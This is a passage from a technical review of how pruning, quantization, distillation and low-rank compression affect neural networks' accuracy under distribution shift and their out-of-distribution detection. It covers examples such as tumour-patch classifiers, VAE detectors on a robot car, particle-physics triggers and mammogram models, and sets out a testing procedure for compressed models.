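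If real networks work this way, the same units respond to both staining and tumour, and pruning a unit removes some information about each. Low-rank approximation can mix directions from several units, so it could keep the tumour features and drop the staining ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that restricting training to the right directions might work, but say that finding them is an open problem. Ordinary low-rank compression keeps the directions in which the weights are strongest, which could include those for staining. Pei and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the theory, because their penalties may have forced the network to separate features that ordinary training would have mixed.

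Zhang and colleagues also distilled large pretrained image encoders such as CLIP by training students to reproduce their features. They then trained linear classifiers on the features of both students and teachers. The students nearly matched their teachers on ordinary data but did much worse on shifted data. On five variants of ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the teachers. They did even worse on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam.

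Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, so a lack of capacity can't explain the loss. But the teachers had learned from far more varied images, and a student trained only on the narrower set couldn't learn how its teacher handled other images. The main results give no figures for the tumour task, but they suggest that a student of a robust pathology model could match its teacher at hospitals in its training data and still fail at a new one.

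### A smaller pathology model

Hospitals may increasingly use large pretrained pathology models instead of training a DenseNet from scratch. Hasan, Yeafi and Islam (2026), in *TAP-Path*, compressed one of these, a vision transformer called Virchow2 with 631 million weights in its encoder. They measured how much each of its 32 blocks changes the data that pass through it:

ν = ‖H_after − H_before‖ / ‖H_before‖.

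They always kept the first four and last four blocks and filled most of the remaining places with the blocks that had the highest ν. The final version has 24 blocks and, partway through the network, discards the 30% of image regions that look least relevant. These changes reduced the encoder to 474 million weights and the computation by 35%. They left the remaining pretrained weights unchanged and trained a new classifier on features from four depths of the network.

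The compressed model reached 88.0% accuracy in sorting images into 32 types of cancer, while the full Virchow2 reached 86.9%. The new classifier may explain the gain, since the compressed model reached only about 85% with a simpler one. In an earlier screening test that used the same simple classifier for every version, the full encoder scored 73.0% and the compressed one 71.6%. That test used only 700 validation images, so the difference is weak evidence that the full encoder is better.

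Hasan and colleagues used data on 32 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection, instead of Camelyon17-WILDS. In an external test on 433 slides of kidney and uterine cancer from another research programme, the compressed model was 91.2% accurate. This tests the model under drift, but it covers only two of the 32 classes, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the model did better on unfamiliar data.

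They also report an AUROC of 0.905 for what they call failure detection. This AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower maximum softmax probability than a randomly chosen right one. All the images in that test belong to the 32 known classes, so a model could score well and still be confident about tissue from a class it had never learned.

Over three training runs, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.07 points on the main test and 0.83 on the external one. Both are far below the 6.4 points in the tumour task. But only the small classifier changed between runs, while Koh and colleagues trained every weight from scratch. Starting from one pretrained encoder may therefore make compression experiments much less noisy, but the results would not show how other encoders respond.

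### Should a detector flag a new hospital?

If a detector should flag only unfamiliar classes, every flag on the fifth hospital's patches is a false alarm. But the baseline model misclassifies nearly 30% of those patches, and a pathologist would probably want to know that before relying on it.

Whether to send all the new hospital's patches for human review depends on the model's accuracy and the cost of its mistakes. If accepting a wrong answer costs c times as much as reviewing a right one unnecessarily, reviewing everything is cheaper when

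c > accuracy / (1 − accuracy).

At 70.3% accuracy, c has to exceed about 2.4, which seems likely for a missed tumour, but at 95% it has to exceed 19. The same new stain could therefore be worth flagging for one network but not for another, even if the two were equally accurate at the familiar hospitals.

A network whose features don't depend on staining is more robust to a new stain but worse at detecting it. If its features have the same distribution at the old and new hospitals, any score that uses only those features has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting the new hospital. Pei and colleagues' penalty on hospital information discourages features that depend on staining, although it applies only to the training hospitals.

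A network can avoid this conflict by keeping information about staining in its features without using it to classify. Suppose each patch has a tumour feature t, which is 2 for tumour and −2 for healthy tissue, and a stain feature s, which is 0 at the familiar hospitals and −3 at the new one. The network predicts tumour if t + a · s is positive, where a is the weight it gives to the stain feature.

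| Network | Accuracy, new hospital | AUROC for the new stain, MSP | AUROC for the new stain, feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the stain (a = 1) | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Keeps the stain but ignores it (a = 0) | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Has lost the stain feature | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first network classifies every patch from the new hospital as healthy. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) doesn't reveal the problem, because the stain lowers the network's confidence on tumour patches and raises it on healthy ones. Sensitivity to staining can therefore ruin a classifier without producing a useful warning. The second network is the most useful, since it classifies correctly and a detector that measures distance between features can still detect the stain.

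Compression could turn the second network into the third. A method that removes whatever the classifier doesn't use would discard the stain feature, and accuracy would stay at 100% at every hospital. Koda and colleagues found that weights useless for classification are often useful for detection, which suggests that this is a realistic risk. Losing the feature would be harmful if it also helped to reveal smudged slides or tissue from another organ, because the detector would then miss those too.

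A benchmark based on Camelyon17-WILDS should test two kinds of detection separately. The first test would use images that the device should clearly reject, such as other organs or damaged slides. A fall in AUROC after compression is bad on this test. The second would use patches from the fifth hospital, where AUROC should be interpreted alongside accuracy. If compression lowers the AUROC from 0.8 to 0.6 while accuracy on those patches rises from 70% to 80%, the network has probably become less sensitive to staining, which most users would welcome. If accuracy falls as well, the device makes more mistakes and gives less warning of them.

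A laboratory usually knows when it starts receiving slides from another hospital, so it doesn't need a detector to find out. Detecting new staining matters more when the laboratory isn't told about the change, for example when a familiar hospital switches to a different dye or replaces its scanner. Camelyon17-WILDS contains no such change over time, so the fifth hospital is only a proxy for one.

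## What happens when the detector itself is compressed for a small device?

Compressing a separate detector network often leaves its AUROC nearly unchanged, even when the network gets worse at the task it was trained for. Results at a fixed threshold are less reassuring, and one simple pruning method badly damaged a small classifier that raises security alarms.

Most of the detectors described so far take their scores from a classifier's outputs or features, so compressing the classifier also changes the detector. An engineer can instead run a second network that only flags unfamiliar inputs. Compressing that network can't change the classifier's accuracy on ordinary or drifted data, so engineers can't use that accuracy to tell whether the compressed detector still works.

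### Detection in a latent space

Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, studied detectors built on variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has two halves. The encoder summarizes an image in a small number of dimensions, called the latent space, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that summary. For each latent dimension j, the encoder gives a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these distributions and a standard normal one:

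D(x) = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²).

A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds nothing to D, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 2.3. Training keeps D low for familiar images, so a high D suggests that an image is unfamiliar. Calculating D requires only the encoder, so the device can leave out the decoder.

The researchers tested two such detectors on images from a small robot car that carries a Jetson Nano, a low-power computer with 2 GB of memory. The first, a β-VAE, detects unusual brightness. They trained it on images taken in low and medium light and used bright images as the unfamiliar inputs. The detector takes D for the latent dimensions that vary most with brightness, compares it with values from a calibration set, and smooths the result over successive frames.

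The second detector uses optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. One encoder handles horizontal motion and another handles vertical motion, and the detector flags an input if the sum of their divergences exceeds a threshold. The unfamiliar inputs in its test had artificial rain or snow. Both detectors were therefore tested on covariate shift, and neither was tested on new kinds of objects.

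### The order of compression

Bansal and colleagues combined three methods in a fixed order. They first chose the precision that each processor runs efficiently, which was 16-bit floating point for the graphics processor and 8-bit integers for the main processor.

They then removed whole layers one at a time. At each step, they set the smallest half of the network's weights to zero and removed the layer with the largest share of zeros. The remaining network became the student, and they repeated the process until AUROC fell below a chosen limit. They call this distillation but give no loss for matching the student to its teacher, so the students may just be smaller autoencoders with ordinary training.

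Finally, they took the last student that met the limit and searched for the highest sparsity at which it still met the limit. This step mainly saves storage, whereas removing layers shortens the running time.

The search assumes that smaller networks detect less well, which wasn't always true. The 8-bit optical-flow detector got worse as layers were removed, but versions with only one or two convolutional layers did better than some larger ones. A search that stops at the first failure could miss these smaller versions.

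Before compression, the brightness detector had an AUROC of 0.852. It detected 95.5% of the bright images but also wrongly flagged 25% of the familiar ones. The table shows how each compression method affected the detector when applied alone.

| Brightness detector | Size | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 67.4 MB | not reported |
| 8-bit, activation ranges set during use | 18.3 MB | 90 ms |
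| 8-bit, activation ranges set in advance | 17.8 MB | 56 ms |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 17.8 MB | 57 ms |
| One fully connected layer removed | 26.7 MB | not reported |
| Last convolutional layer removed | 1.6 MB | not reported |

Quantization preserved detection best, and quantization-aware training (QAT) raised AUROC slightly above the original's. Removing the convolutional layer did more harm than removing the fully connected one.

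The paper reports that compression cut this detector's running time by 38%, with AUROC 1% below the original. But the two 8-bit versions, which take 90 and 56 milliseconds, also differ by 38%, so the comparison may not be with the uncompressed network. For the optical-flow detector, the full procedure cut running time by 20% on the graphics processor and 28% on the main processor, and kept AUROC within 5% of the original. The procedure needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to measure AUROC at each step, so it may choose a network that works well on rain but poorly on unfamiliar inputs that weren't among the examples.

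### Why a worse autoencoder can still detect

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the optical-flow detector tolerated compression because removing layers or weights raised D for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the unfamiliar ones still scored higher. When about 90% of the weights were zero, D collapsed for every image and no longer separated the two groups.

This explanation applies to AUROC but not to a fixed threshold. Compressing the optical-flow detector raises D for familiar images too, so the old threshold would cause more false alarms and an engineer would have to reset it. For the brightness detector, the engineer could correct for such a shift by running its calibration images through the compressed encoder.

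The explanation fits the brightness detector less well. Its total training loss stayed flat until about 60% of the weights were removed, but its AUROC dropped sharply after about 50%. Neither a flat loss nor a rising one therefore reliably indicates whether AUROC has dropped.

### Tests at a strict threshold

Particle physicists use similar detectors to pick out unusual collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, where the first filter has about a microsecond to accept or reject each collision. In *Autoencoders on FPGAs for real-time, unsupervised new physics detection at 40 MHz*, Govorkova, Puljak and colleagues (2021) removed half the weights of a VAE encoder and quantized the rest to 8 bits after training. The compressed encoder took 80 nanoseconds per collision, and its AUROC was unchanged to the nearest percentage point for all four kinds of simulated new particle.

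They also set a threshold that let only one ordinary collision in 100,000 raise an alarm. At that threshold, the share of one signal that the detector caught fell from 5.27% to 3.41%. Some of this drop may be chance, since only about 32 of the test set's about 3.2 million ordinary collisions lay above the threshold. But Ge, Addepalli and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Classical Hardware Acceleration of Quantum Autoencoders for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* and explained it. At low precision, many ordinary collisions get identical scores, which barely affects AUROC but disturbs the extreme scores that a strict threshold depends on.

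Govorkova and colleagues preferred post-training quantization for their VAEs because quantization-aware training (QAT) gave unstable results. QAT optimizes reconstruction, but the detector uses a different quantity, D, so the model that reconstructs best may not detect best. QAT's success with the brightness detector may therefore not carry over to other VAEs.

Discarding the decoder can also worsen detection. The robot-car study doesn't measure this effect because its baseline had already dropped the decoder. In *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection*, Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a full VAE, which scores collisions by reconstruction error, with its encoder alone. They also trained small student networks to predict either the full VAE's score or the encoder's. The table shows the share of each simulated signal detected when one in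 1,000 ordinary collisions raises a false alarm.

| Detector | Four leptons | Charged boson | Leptoquark | Two taus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VAE | 3.7% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Encoder only | 1.5% | 7.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Small neural student of the encoder | 2.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Decision-tree student of the full VAE | 2.5% | 8.4% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

Without the decoder, AUROC on the four-lepton signal fell from 0.937 to 0.838. The decision-tree student caught slightly more of the signals on average than the full VAE (4.3% against 3.9%), but about a third less of the four-lepton signal. The smallest neural student did better on that signal than the two larger ones, so size was also a poor predictor of performance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a student too small to copy its teacher exactly learns a smoother score, which sometimes works better. Losses on particular signals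 are hard to guard against because people use these detectors when they don't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

### A starved first layer

Pruning can do much more harm when it removes the same share of weights from every layer. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) studied a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, one harmless and 33 kinds of attack. All 34 types were in the training data, so the study tests classification, not out-of-distribution detection, although the network is still meant to raise alarms on a small device.

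The network's first layer has only 192 weights, three in each of 64 filters. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer leaves 38 in the first. If those were spread at random, each filter would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of keeping at least one weight, so about 31 filters would stay connected. The pruned networks had about 35 connected filters, and all the later layers depended on them.

After pruning, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%, and macro F1, which weights every traffic type equally, fell by half. The network still classified most attacks as attacks but often assigned them the wrong type. It also flagged 56.3% of harmless traffic, up from 28.6%. Scoring the network only on whether it separated harmful from harmless traffic would have missed the problem, because F1 on that task rose slightly.

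To find the cause, Biswas changed how the pruning treated the first layer while keeping overall sparsity almost the same. The results are averages over five separately trained networks.

| Treatment | First-layer weights left | Macro F1 | Traffic types damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 192 | 0.542 | none |
| 80% of every layer | 38 | 0.271 | 17 |
| 80% of every layer except the first | 192 | 0.529 | 2 |
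| 80% overall, one threshold for all layers | 136 | 0.527 | 0 |
| 80% of every layer, statistics recomputed | 38 | 0.502 | 1 |

Protecting those 192 weights prevented about 95% of the loss. Pruning the first layer harder while keeping the other layers at 80% sparsity steadily increased the loss. A perceptron with a much larger input layer lost almost nothing at 80% sparsity but collapsed when Biswas cut its input layer to 38 weights. On a second traffic dataset, the first layer accounted for about 75% of the loss.

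The distribution of the surviving weights across filters matters as well as their number. With 96 first-layer weights spread over all 64 filters, macro F1 fell by 0.018, but with the same number confined to 32 filters it fell by 0.212. Biswas had predicted that collapse would begin at a fixed number of weights, but reports that the prediction failed.

The last row of the table shows a repair that changes no weights. Many networks normalize each channel between layers:

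y = γ · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are running estimates of the channel's mean and variance from training, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant. After pruning and fine-tuning, μ was off by up to 0.77 standard deviations in a few first-layer channels. For example, if a channel's true mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.5, a stored mean of 0.6 makes every normalized value 0.8 too high before γ is applied. Recomputing the estimates from about 800,000 unlabelled training records recovered 85% of the lost macro F1 and brought false alarms down to 33.3%, but it recovered only 38% of the lost macro F1 on the second dataset.

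The failure is specific to very small layers. If the robot car's optical-flow encoder takes its six motion fields as six channels, each first-layer filter has 150 weights, and random pruning at 80% would almost never disconnect a filter. Storing the traffic classifier's weights as 16-bit numbers, or its last layer as 8-bit integers, left its macro F1 unchanged.

### An uncertainty signal for microcontrollers

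Microcontrollers may have less than a megabyte of permanent storage, too little for many separate detector networks. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, instead add small 8-bit predictors to an existing classifier. At two points in the network, a predictor takes a short summary of one layer's activations and predicts the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each activation a_i in the next. The surprise at that point is the average of

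((a_i − μ_i)/σ_i)².

If the prediction is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 2.3 adds 0.36 to the sum and an activation of 4.0 adds 16. The method combines the surprise from both points, and usually the classifier's confidence, into one uncertainty score. It needs only one pass through the network and no memory of earlier inputs.

Lamaakal and colleagues report that the detector adds a few tens of kilobytes of storage and less than about 2% more computation. That is plausible. Predicting 128 activations from a 64-number summary takes 2 · 128 · 64 weights and 2 · 128 constants, about 17 kilobytes at 8 bits, plus the weights that produce the summary.

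The researchers' measurements on real chips don't isolate how much SNAP-UQ adds to a network's size and running time. For a classifier of small photographs on the smaller chip, the version with SNAP-UQ took 158 kilobytes and 178 milliseconds, while the baseline took 180 kilobytes and 260 milliseconds. Adding predictors can't by itself make a network smaller and faster, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers compiled the two versions. Two kinds of ensemble didn't fit on that chip.

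One test measured how well SNAP-UQ's score detected drops in the classifier's accuracy as a stream of inputs became more corrupted. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.66 for handwritten digits and 0.65 for spoken commands, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for the baseline, which uses the classifier's outputs. SNAP-UQ also reacted sooner, after a median of 24 frames instead of 42 on digits and 41 instead of 67 on speech. It monitors for harmful drift but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

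SNAP-UQ separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.86 for clothing versus digits, 0.92 for other sounds versus spoken commands, and 0.94 for street numbers versus small colour photographs. On the last of these tests, the baseline reached 0.88 and a specialized detector called G-ODIN reached 0.95.

The other two comparisons are less trustworthy. The baseline's AUROC on digits was 0.07, so reversing its score would give 0.93, better than SNAP-UQ. On speech, each of the seven competing methods has exactly the same AUROC for detecting unfamiliar sounds as for detecting the classifier's mistakes, which looks like a copying error.

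The predictors learn how activations normally change from layer to layer in one network. If an engineer later prunes that network or lowers its precision, its activations may differ even for familiar inputs, so the predictors would probably need retraining.

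## How can a compressed model be checked and repaired before use?

Running the dense and compressed models on the same inputs reveals most of the problems described so far, if the inputs include drifted and unfamiliar ones. Some have simple repairs, such as resetting the detector's threshold. Checks that need no labels can show where compression changed an answer, but not where both models are wrong.

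### A test procedure

The test needs a familiar, a drifted and an unfamiliar set of inputs, none of which were used in training or compression. For the tumour device, the familiar set could be patches from new patients at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The drifted set could be patches made with a different stain or scanner, and the unfamiliar set could be patches from other organs and damaged slides.

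1. Run both models on all three sets and save every prediction and detection score.
2. Compare accuracy on familiar and drifted inputs, separately for each class and each kind of drift.
3. Compare AUROC separately for each kind of unfamiliar input.
4. Reset the compressed model's threshold using half of the familiar set. Then count false alarms on the other half and misses on the unfamiliar set.
5. Look at the inputs that only one of the two models flags.

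Testing a compressed model only on familiar inputs can miss the accuracy it loses under drift. The 4-bit networks in *Recti-Q* kept their ordinary accuracy but lost several points on drifted inputs, and Cha and colleagues found that the gap between accuracy on ordinary and corrupted inputs grew from 28.7 points at full precision to 48.4 at 3 bits. The drifted test set should include noise, which harms pruned networks most, and reduced contrast, which harmed some quantized networks more.

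Testing both models on the same inputs also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 drifted images, compression turns 60 right answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. If each model were tested on a different set of 1,000 images, with accuracy near 80%, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and a 2-point loss could easily be due to chance.

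The test should use the compressed file that will run on the device, because different conversion tools can affect the same model differently. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the study of phone conversion tools, reports that the photograph classifier lost 2.7 points on images with Gaussian noise after Apple's 8-bit conversion but only 0.4 points after Google's. Comparing total accuracy isn't enough, because individual answers can change without affecting it. One wildlife classifier in the study had exactly the same accuracy on new cameras after conversion to 16 bits, but gave different answers on 216 images.

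### Resetting the threshold

Suppose an engineer has 20 familiar images and wants the detector to accept 95% of them, so only the lowest-scoring image should be rejected. With the dense model, the lowest scores are 5.1, 6.0 and 6.3, and the engineer sets the threshold at 6.0. After compression, the lowest scores are 4.2, 4.6, 5.0, 5.5, 5.8 and 6.1. The old threshold would reject five of the 20 images. Lowering it to 4.6 brings this back to one.

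Suppose an unfamiliar image scores 5.2 with both models. The dense model flags it, but the compressed model accepts it at the new threshold. Resetting the threshold restores the false alarm rate, but it can't undo changes that compression made to how images rank by score.

To reset the threshold, the engineer needs to know that the 20 images are familiar, but not which class each belongs to. Measuring misses also requires some images known to be unfamiliar. If none are available, *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* suggests instead using familiar images that the model misclassifies, which the engineer can find only with class labels. In the paper's tests, the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones was always stricter than the best threshold for unfamiliar images, so a threshold set this way would tend to flag too many images.

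Twenty images are too few in practice. With 1,000 independent images, the actual false-alarm rate would usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Patches from the same slide aren't independent, so the tumour device would need many slides as well as many patches.

If AUROC has fallen, the engineer has to change the model. For a pruned network with stored channel averages, recomputing those averages is a good first step, because it needs only unlabelled data and recovered most of the loss in Biswas's traffic classifier. Tuning the logit scale can repair calibration, and retraining on noisy images can restore robustness to noise. Either fix can make something else worse, so the engineer should repeat the whole test afterwards. If no repair works, the remaining option is to compress the model less.

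### Checking answers without labels

In medicine, labels for new data are expensive because an expert has to provide them. Kotla and Gomez (October 2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, tested a check that doesn't need them. They trained four networks to classify abnormalities in mammograms as malignant or benign, then used post-training quantization to reduce the weights and activations from 32 bits to 8. For each image, they calculated the cosine similarity between the dense model's class probabilities p and the quantized model's q:

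sim(p, q) = Σ_i p_i q_i / (√(Σ_i p_i²) · √(Σ_i q_i²)).

Identical outputs have a similarity of 1. If the dense model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.9 and the quantized one gives it 0.6, the similarity is 0.89. If the quantized model gives it 0.4, which flips the answer, the similarity is 0.64. Kotla and Gomez used 0.8 as the cut-off. The table combines three training runs, with 1,152 predictions per network.

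| Network | Accuracy, 32-bit → 8-bit | Predictions below 0.8 | 8-bit accuracy below 0.8 | 8-bit accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% → 66.5% | 123 | 30.1% | 70.8% |
| VGG-16 | 72.4% → 70.3% | 56 | 28.6% | 72.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% → 68.5% | 211 | 44.5% | 73.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% → 65.3% | 114 | 26.3% | 69.6% |

The similarity check identified unreliable answers better than the quantized model's own confidence did. ResNet-50's accuracy was 30.3 points lower on the quarter of predictions with the lowest similarity than on the rest. Splitting the predictions by confidence instead gave a difference of 17.4 points. Similarity also gave a larger difference for the other three networks, though only by 1.8 points for VGG-16.

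The check mostly finds flipped answers, where the two models disagree. With two classes, the similarity can fall below 0.8 without a flip only if one model's confidence is above 87% and the other's is below 57%. When an answer flips, exactly one of the models is right. Below the cut-off, the dense ResNet-50 was right about 70% of the time and the quantized one about 31%, so the dense model's answer is the better one to use. For Wide ResNet-50, the figures were 52% and 45%, so the dense model's answer was hardly better than chance.

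The number of predictions below the cut-off therefore doesn't reliably show how much accuracy a model has lost. Wide ResNet-50 had the most such predictions but lost only 1 point of accuracy, because almost as many predictions flipped from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The check also misses flips near 50%. If the probability of "malignant" falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the diagnosis changes but the similarity is 0.98.

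Agreement can't reveal errors that both models share. The quantized model is a copy of the dense one, so it repeats most of its mistakes. If both classify a malignant tumour as benign with 95% confidence, their similarity is 1. Even in the highest range of similarity, from 0.95 to 1, both versions of each network were right only about 74% to 78% of the time. The same problem would arise if images from a new scanner caused both models to make the same errors, or if an image showed something other than a breast. High similarity shows that quantization changed the output little, but it doesn't show that the image resembles the training data.

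The results also varied between training runs. In one run, 94 of the 384 ViT-B/16 predictions fell below the cut-off, and in another only 4 did. So an engineer should check the exact model that will go on the device, not another trained the same way.

Computing the similarity requires running the dense model on every image, which may be impossible on a small device. Zhou and colleagues propose a check that needs the dense model only during preparation. The engineer runs both models on unlabelled inputs and, for each one, records the largest change that quantization caused in the gap between the top logit and any other. For instance, if quantization raises the top logit by 0.4 and lowers another by 0.3, the gap between them changes by 0.7. The engineer then picks a threshold that exceeds the recorded change for, say, 90% of the inputs. In use, the device accepts an answer only if the top logit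 exceeds the next highest by at least the threshold.

With the threshold set this way, 85% of a 4-bit ViT-B/16's answers met it, and only 1.5% of those differed from the dense model's. The device can send inputs whose answers miss the threshold to a dense model elsewhere. When Zhou and colleagues sent the quarter of inputs with the smallest leads, they recovered 85% to 93% of the accuracy lost to quantization. If the quantized model runs 4.5 times as fast, this takes 1/4.5 + 0.25, or 47%, of the computation needed to run the dense model on every input.

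They warn that the check will become less reliable under drift, because the threshold relies on inputs resembling those used in preparation. The check can also miss changed predictions when confidence is high. On small photographs, Hu and colleagues found 226 cases in which the dense and quantized models disagreed even though a model's top class led the next by more than 0.95 in probability, all from Google's 8-bit conversion.

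### Can a compressed model still adapt?

Some engineers plan to deal with drift after deployment through test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Corti, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) found in *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation* that this works less well as compression increases.

One study compressed ResNet-18 and ViT-Base in five ways and tested the compressed models on severely corrupted images. Two of the methods were magnitude and Taylor pruning, applied to whole channels. The third, Wanda, uses the size of both the weights and the activations that pass through them. The fourth, Optimal Brain Damage, resembles Taylor pruning but uses second derivatives. The fifth, folding, groups similar channels and replaces each group with its average.

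The researchers then adapted each network with unlabelled images. For ResNet-18, they used a method that makes predictions more confident by reducing their entropy. For ViT-Base, they mainly used one that makes the predictions for an image and an altered copy agree. They compared both with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusted the same parameters for the same number of steps but used the correct labels. The compressed networks still did well with supervised fine-tuning, but the accuracy they reached without labels fell further behind it as compression increased, especially on ImageNet. Corti and colleagues call this "silent plasticity loss" because a test of ordinary accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

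The formulas for the gradients explain part of the gap. With C classes, the gradient of the entropy is

−Σ_c log(C · p_c) · ∇p_c,

while the gradient of the supervised loss for an image with true class y is

−(1/p_y) · ∇p_y.

Compression often makes predictions less certain. If a network with ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1, every log(C · p_c) is log 1, or zero, so the network learns nothing from the image. The supervised gradient doesn't disappear, because the factor 1/p_y is 10. The method used for ViT-Base has a similar weakness. If compression makes the predictions for both versions of an image nearly uniform, they already agree, so the network learns little from them.

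A compressed network can also be confidently wrong, and reducing entropy then makes it more confident in the wrong class. On small photographs, the entropy gradient began to point away from the supervised gradient when pruning had removed 45% to 65% of the weights. On ImageNet, the two gradients already conflicted when only 1% of the weights had been removed, so compression can't be the main cause there. When the researchers used labels to exclude the confident mistakes, the cosine similarity between the gradients rose to about 0.9.

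Wanda and Taylor pruning preserved adaptability better than magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage did. Folding was the better of the two methods that need no data. At 39% sparsity, magnitude pruning left at least one layer of ViT-Base with almost no resemblance to the same layer in the dense network, and adaptation didn't restore the resemblance. Folding kept much more of it.

Size alone doesn't explain the loss, since smaller dense networks with the same number of weights kept more of their ability to adapt. But those networks were fully trained, while the compressed ones don't seem to have been retrained, apart from updates to the channel statistics in ResNet-18. Retraining after compression might restore some adaptability. The study didn't test quantization; Cha and colleagues, among others, have developed separate adaptation methods for quantized networks.

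An engineer who plans to rely on adaptation should test it on the compressed model with labelled, drifted images. Adaptation may also disturb the detector, because a method that makes predictions more confident could also raise the maximum softmax probability of unfamiliar images. The engineer would therefore need to recheck the threshold after adaptation.

### The data used during compression

Many post-training methods use a small calibration set to decide what to keep. González-Martínez (2025), in *BALF*, tested what happens when that set has drifted. BALF is a low-rank method that needs no retraining or labels. Ordinary truncation minimizes the error in the weights W, while BALF minimizes the error in each layer's output on the calibration inputs X:

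‖XW − XŴ‖², where Ŵ is the low-rank version.

Suppose a layer has two directions with weights of 1 and 3, and the compression method can keep only one. Ordinary truncation keeps the second because its weight is larger. But suppose the calibration activations have a size of 10 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. Dropping the first then causes an output error of 10, while dropping the second causes an error of 0.3, so BALF drops the second. If images from a new hospital have activations of 5 along the second direction, the error from dropping it rises to 15.

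González-Martínez compressed image classifiers using drifted calibration images and tested them on ordinary ones. Calibrating with ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, did not lower accuracy. Calibrating with artificially corrupted images barely lowered accuracy for some corruptions, but lowered it substantially for the more extreme ones.

This suggests that a calibration set needn't match the intended data exactly, but that an engineer should remove badly damaged images from it. The test didn't cover the more common case, in which the engineer calibrates on ordinary images and the device later receives drifted ones. It also measured only accuracy. A detector may need a direction that familiar images hardly use, so calibrating only on familiar images could harm detection without affecting ordinary accuracy.

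Trying several calibration sets takes little time. BALF compressed each ImageNet model in under four minutes on an older graphics card, and 1,024 to 2,048 calibration images were often enough.

### What the checks cost

Collecting and labelling suitable inputs usually takes much more work than the computation. Kotla and Gomez compared the dense and quantized outputs on an ordinary processor in less than a minute per network.

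| Check | What it needs | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar and drifted inputs | Class labels for both sets | Other kinds of drift, and detection |
| AUROC and misses | Examples of unfamiliar inputs | Other kinds of unfamiliar input |
| Resetting the threshold | Familiar inputs without class labels | How many unfamiliar inputs pass |
| Comparing the inputs flagged | Both models, no labels | Which model is right |
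| Similarity of outputs | Both models for every input, no labels | Errors that both models share |
| Lead of the top logit | Both models during preparation, no labels | Shared errors, and inputs unlike those used in preparation |
| Trial adaptation | Drifted inputs, with labels to measure the result | Other kinds of drift |

A mathematical bound could reduce the dependence on test inputs. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *T3C*, estimate the most that compression can change a model's logits by adding up, over all layers,

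L · ‖ΔW‖ · α.

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the error in a layer's weights, α is the typical size of the activations entering it, and L is how much the later layers can amplify an error. A layer with values of 2, 0.01 and 10 adds 0.2 to the total. But α comes from calibration data, so this bound, like Pourkamali-Anaraki's for the last layer, may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers leave tests under drift to future work.
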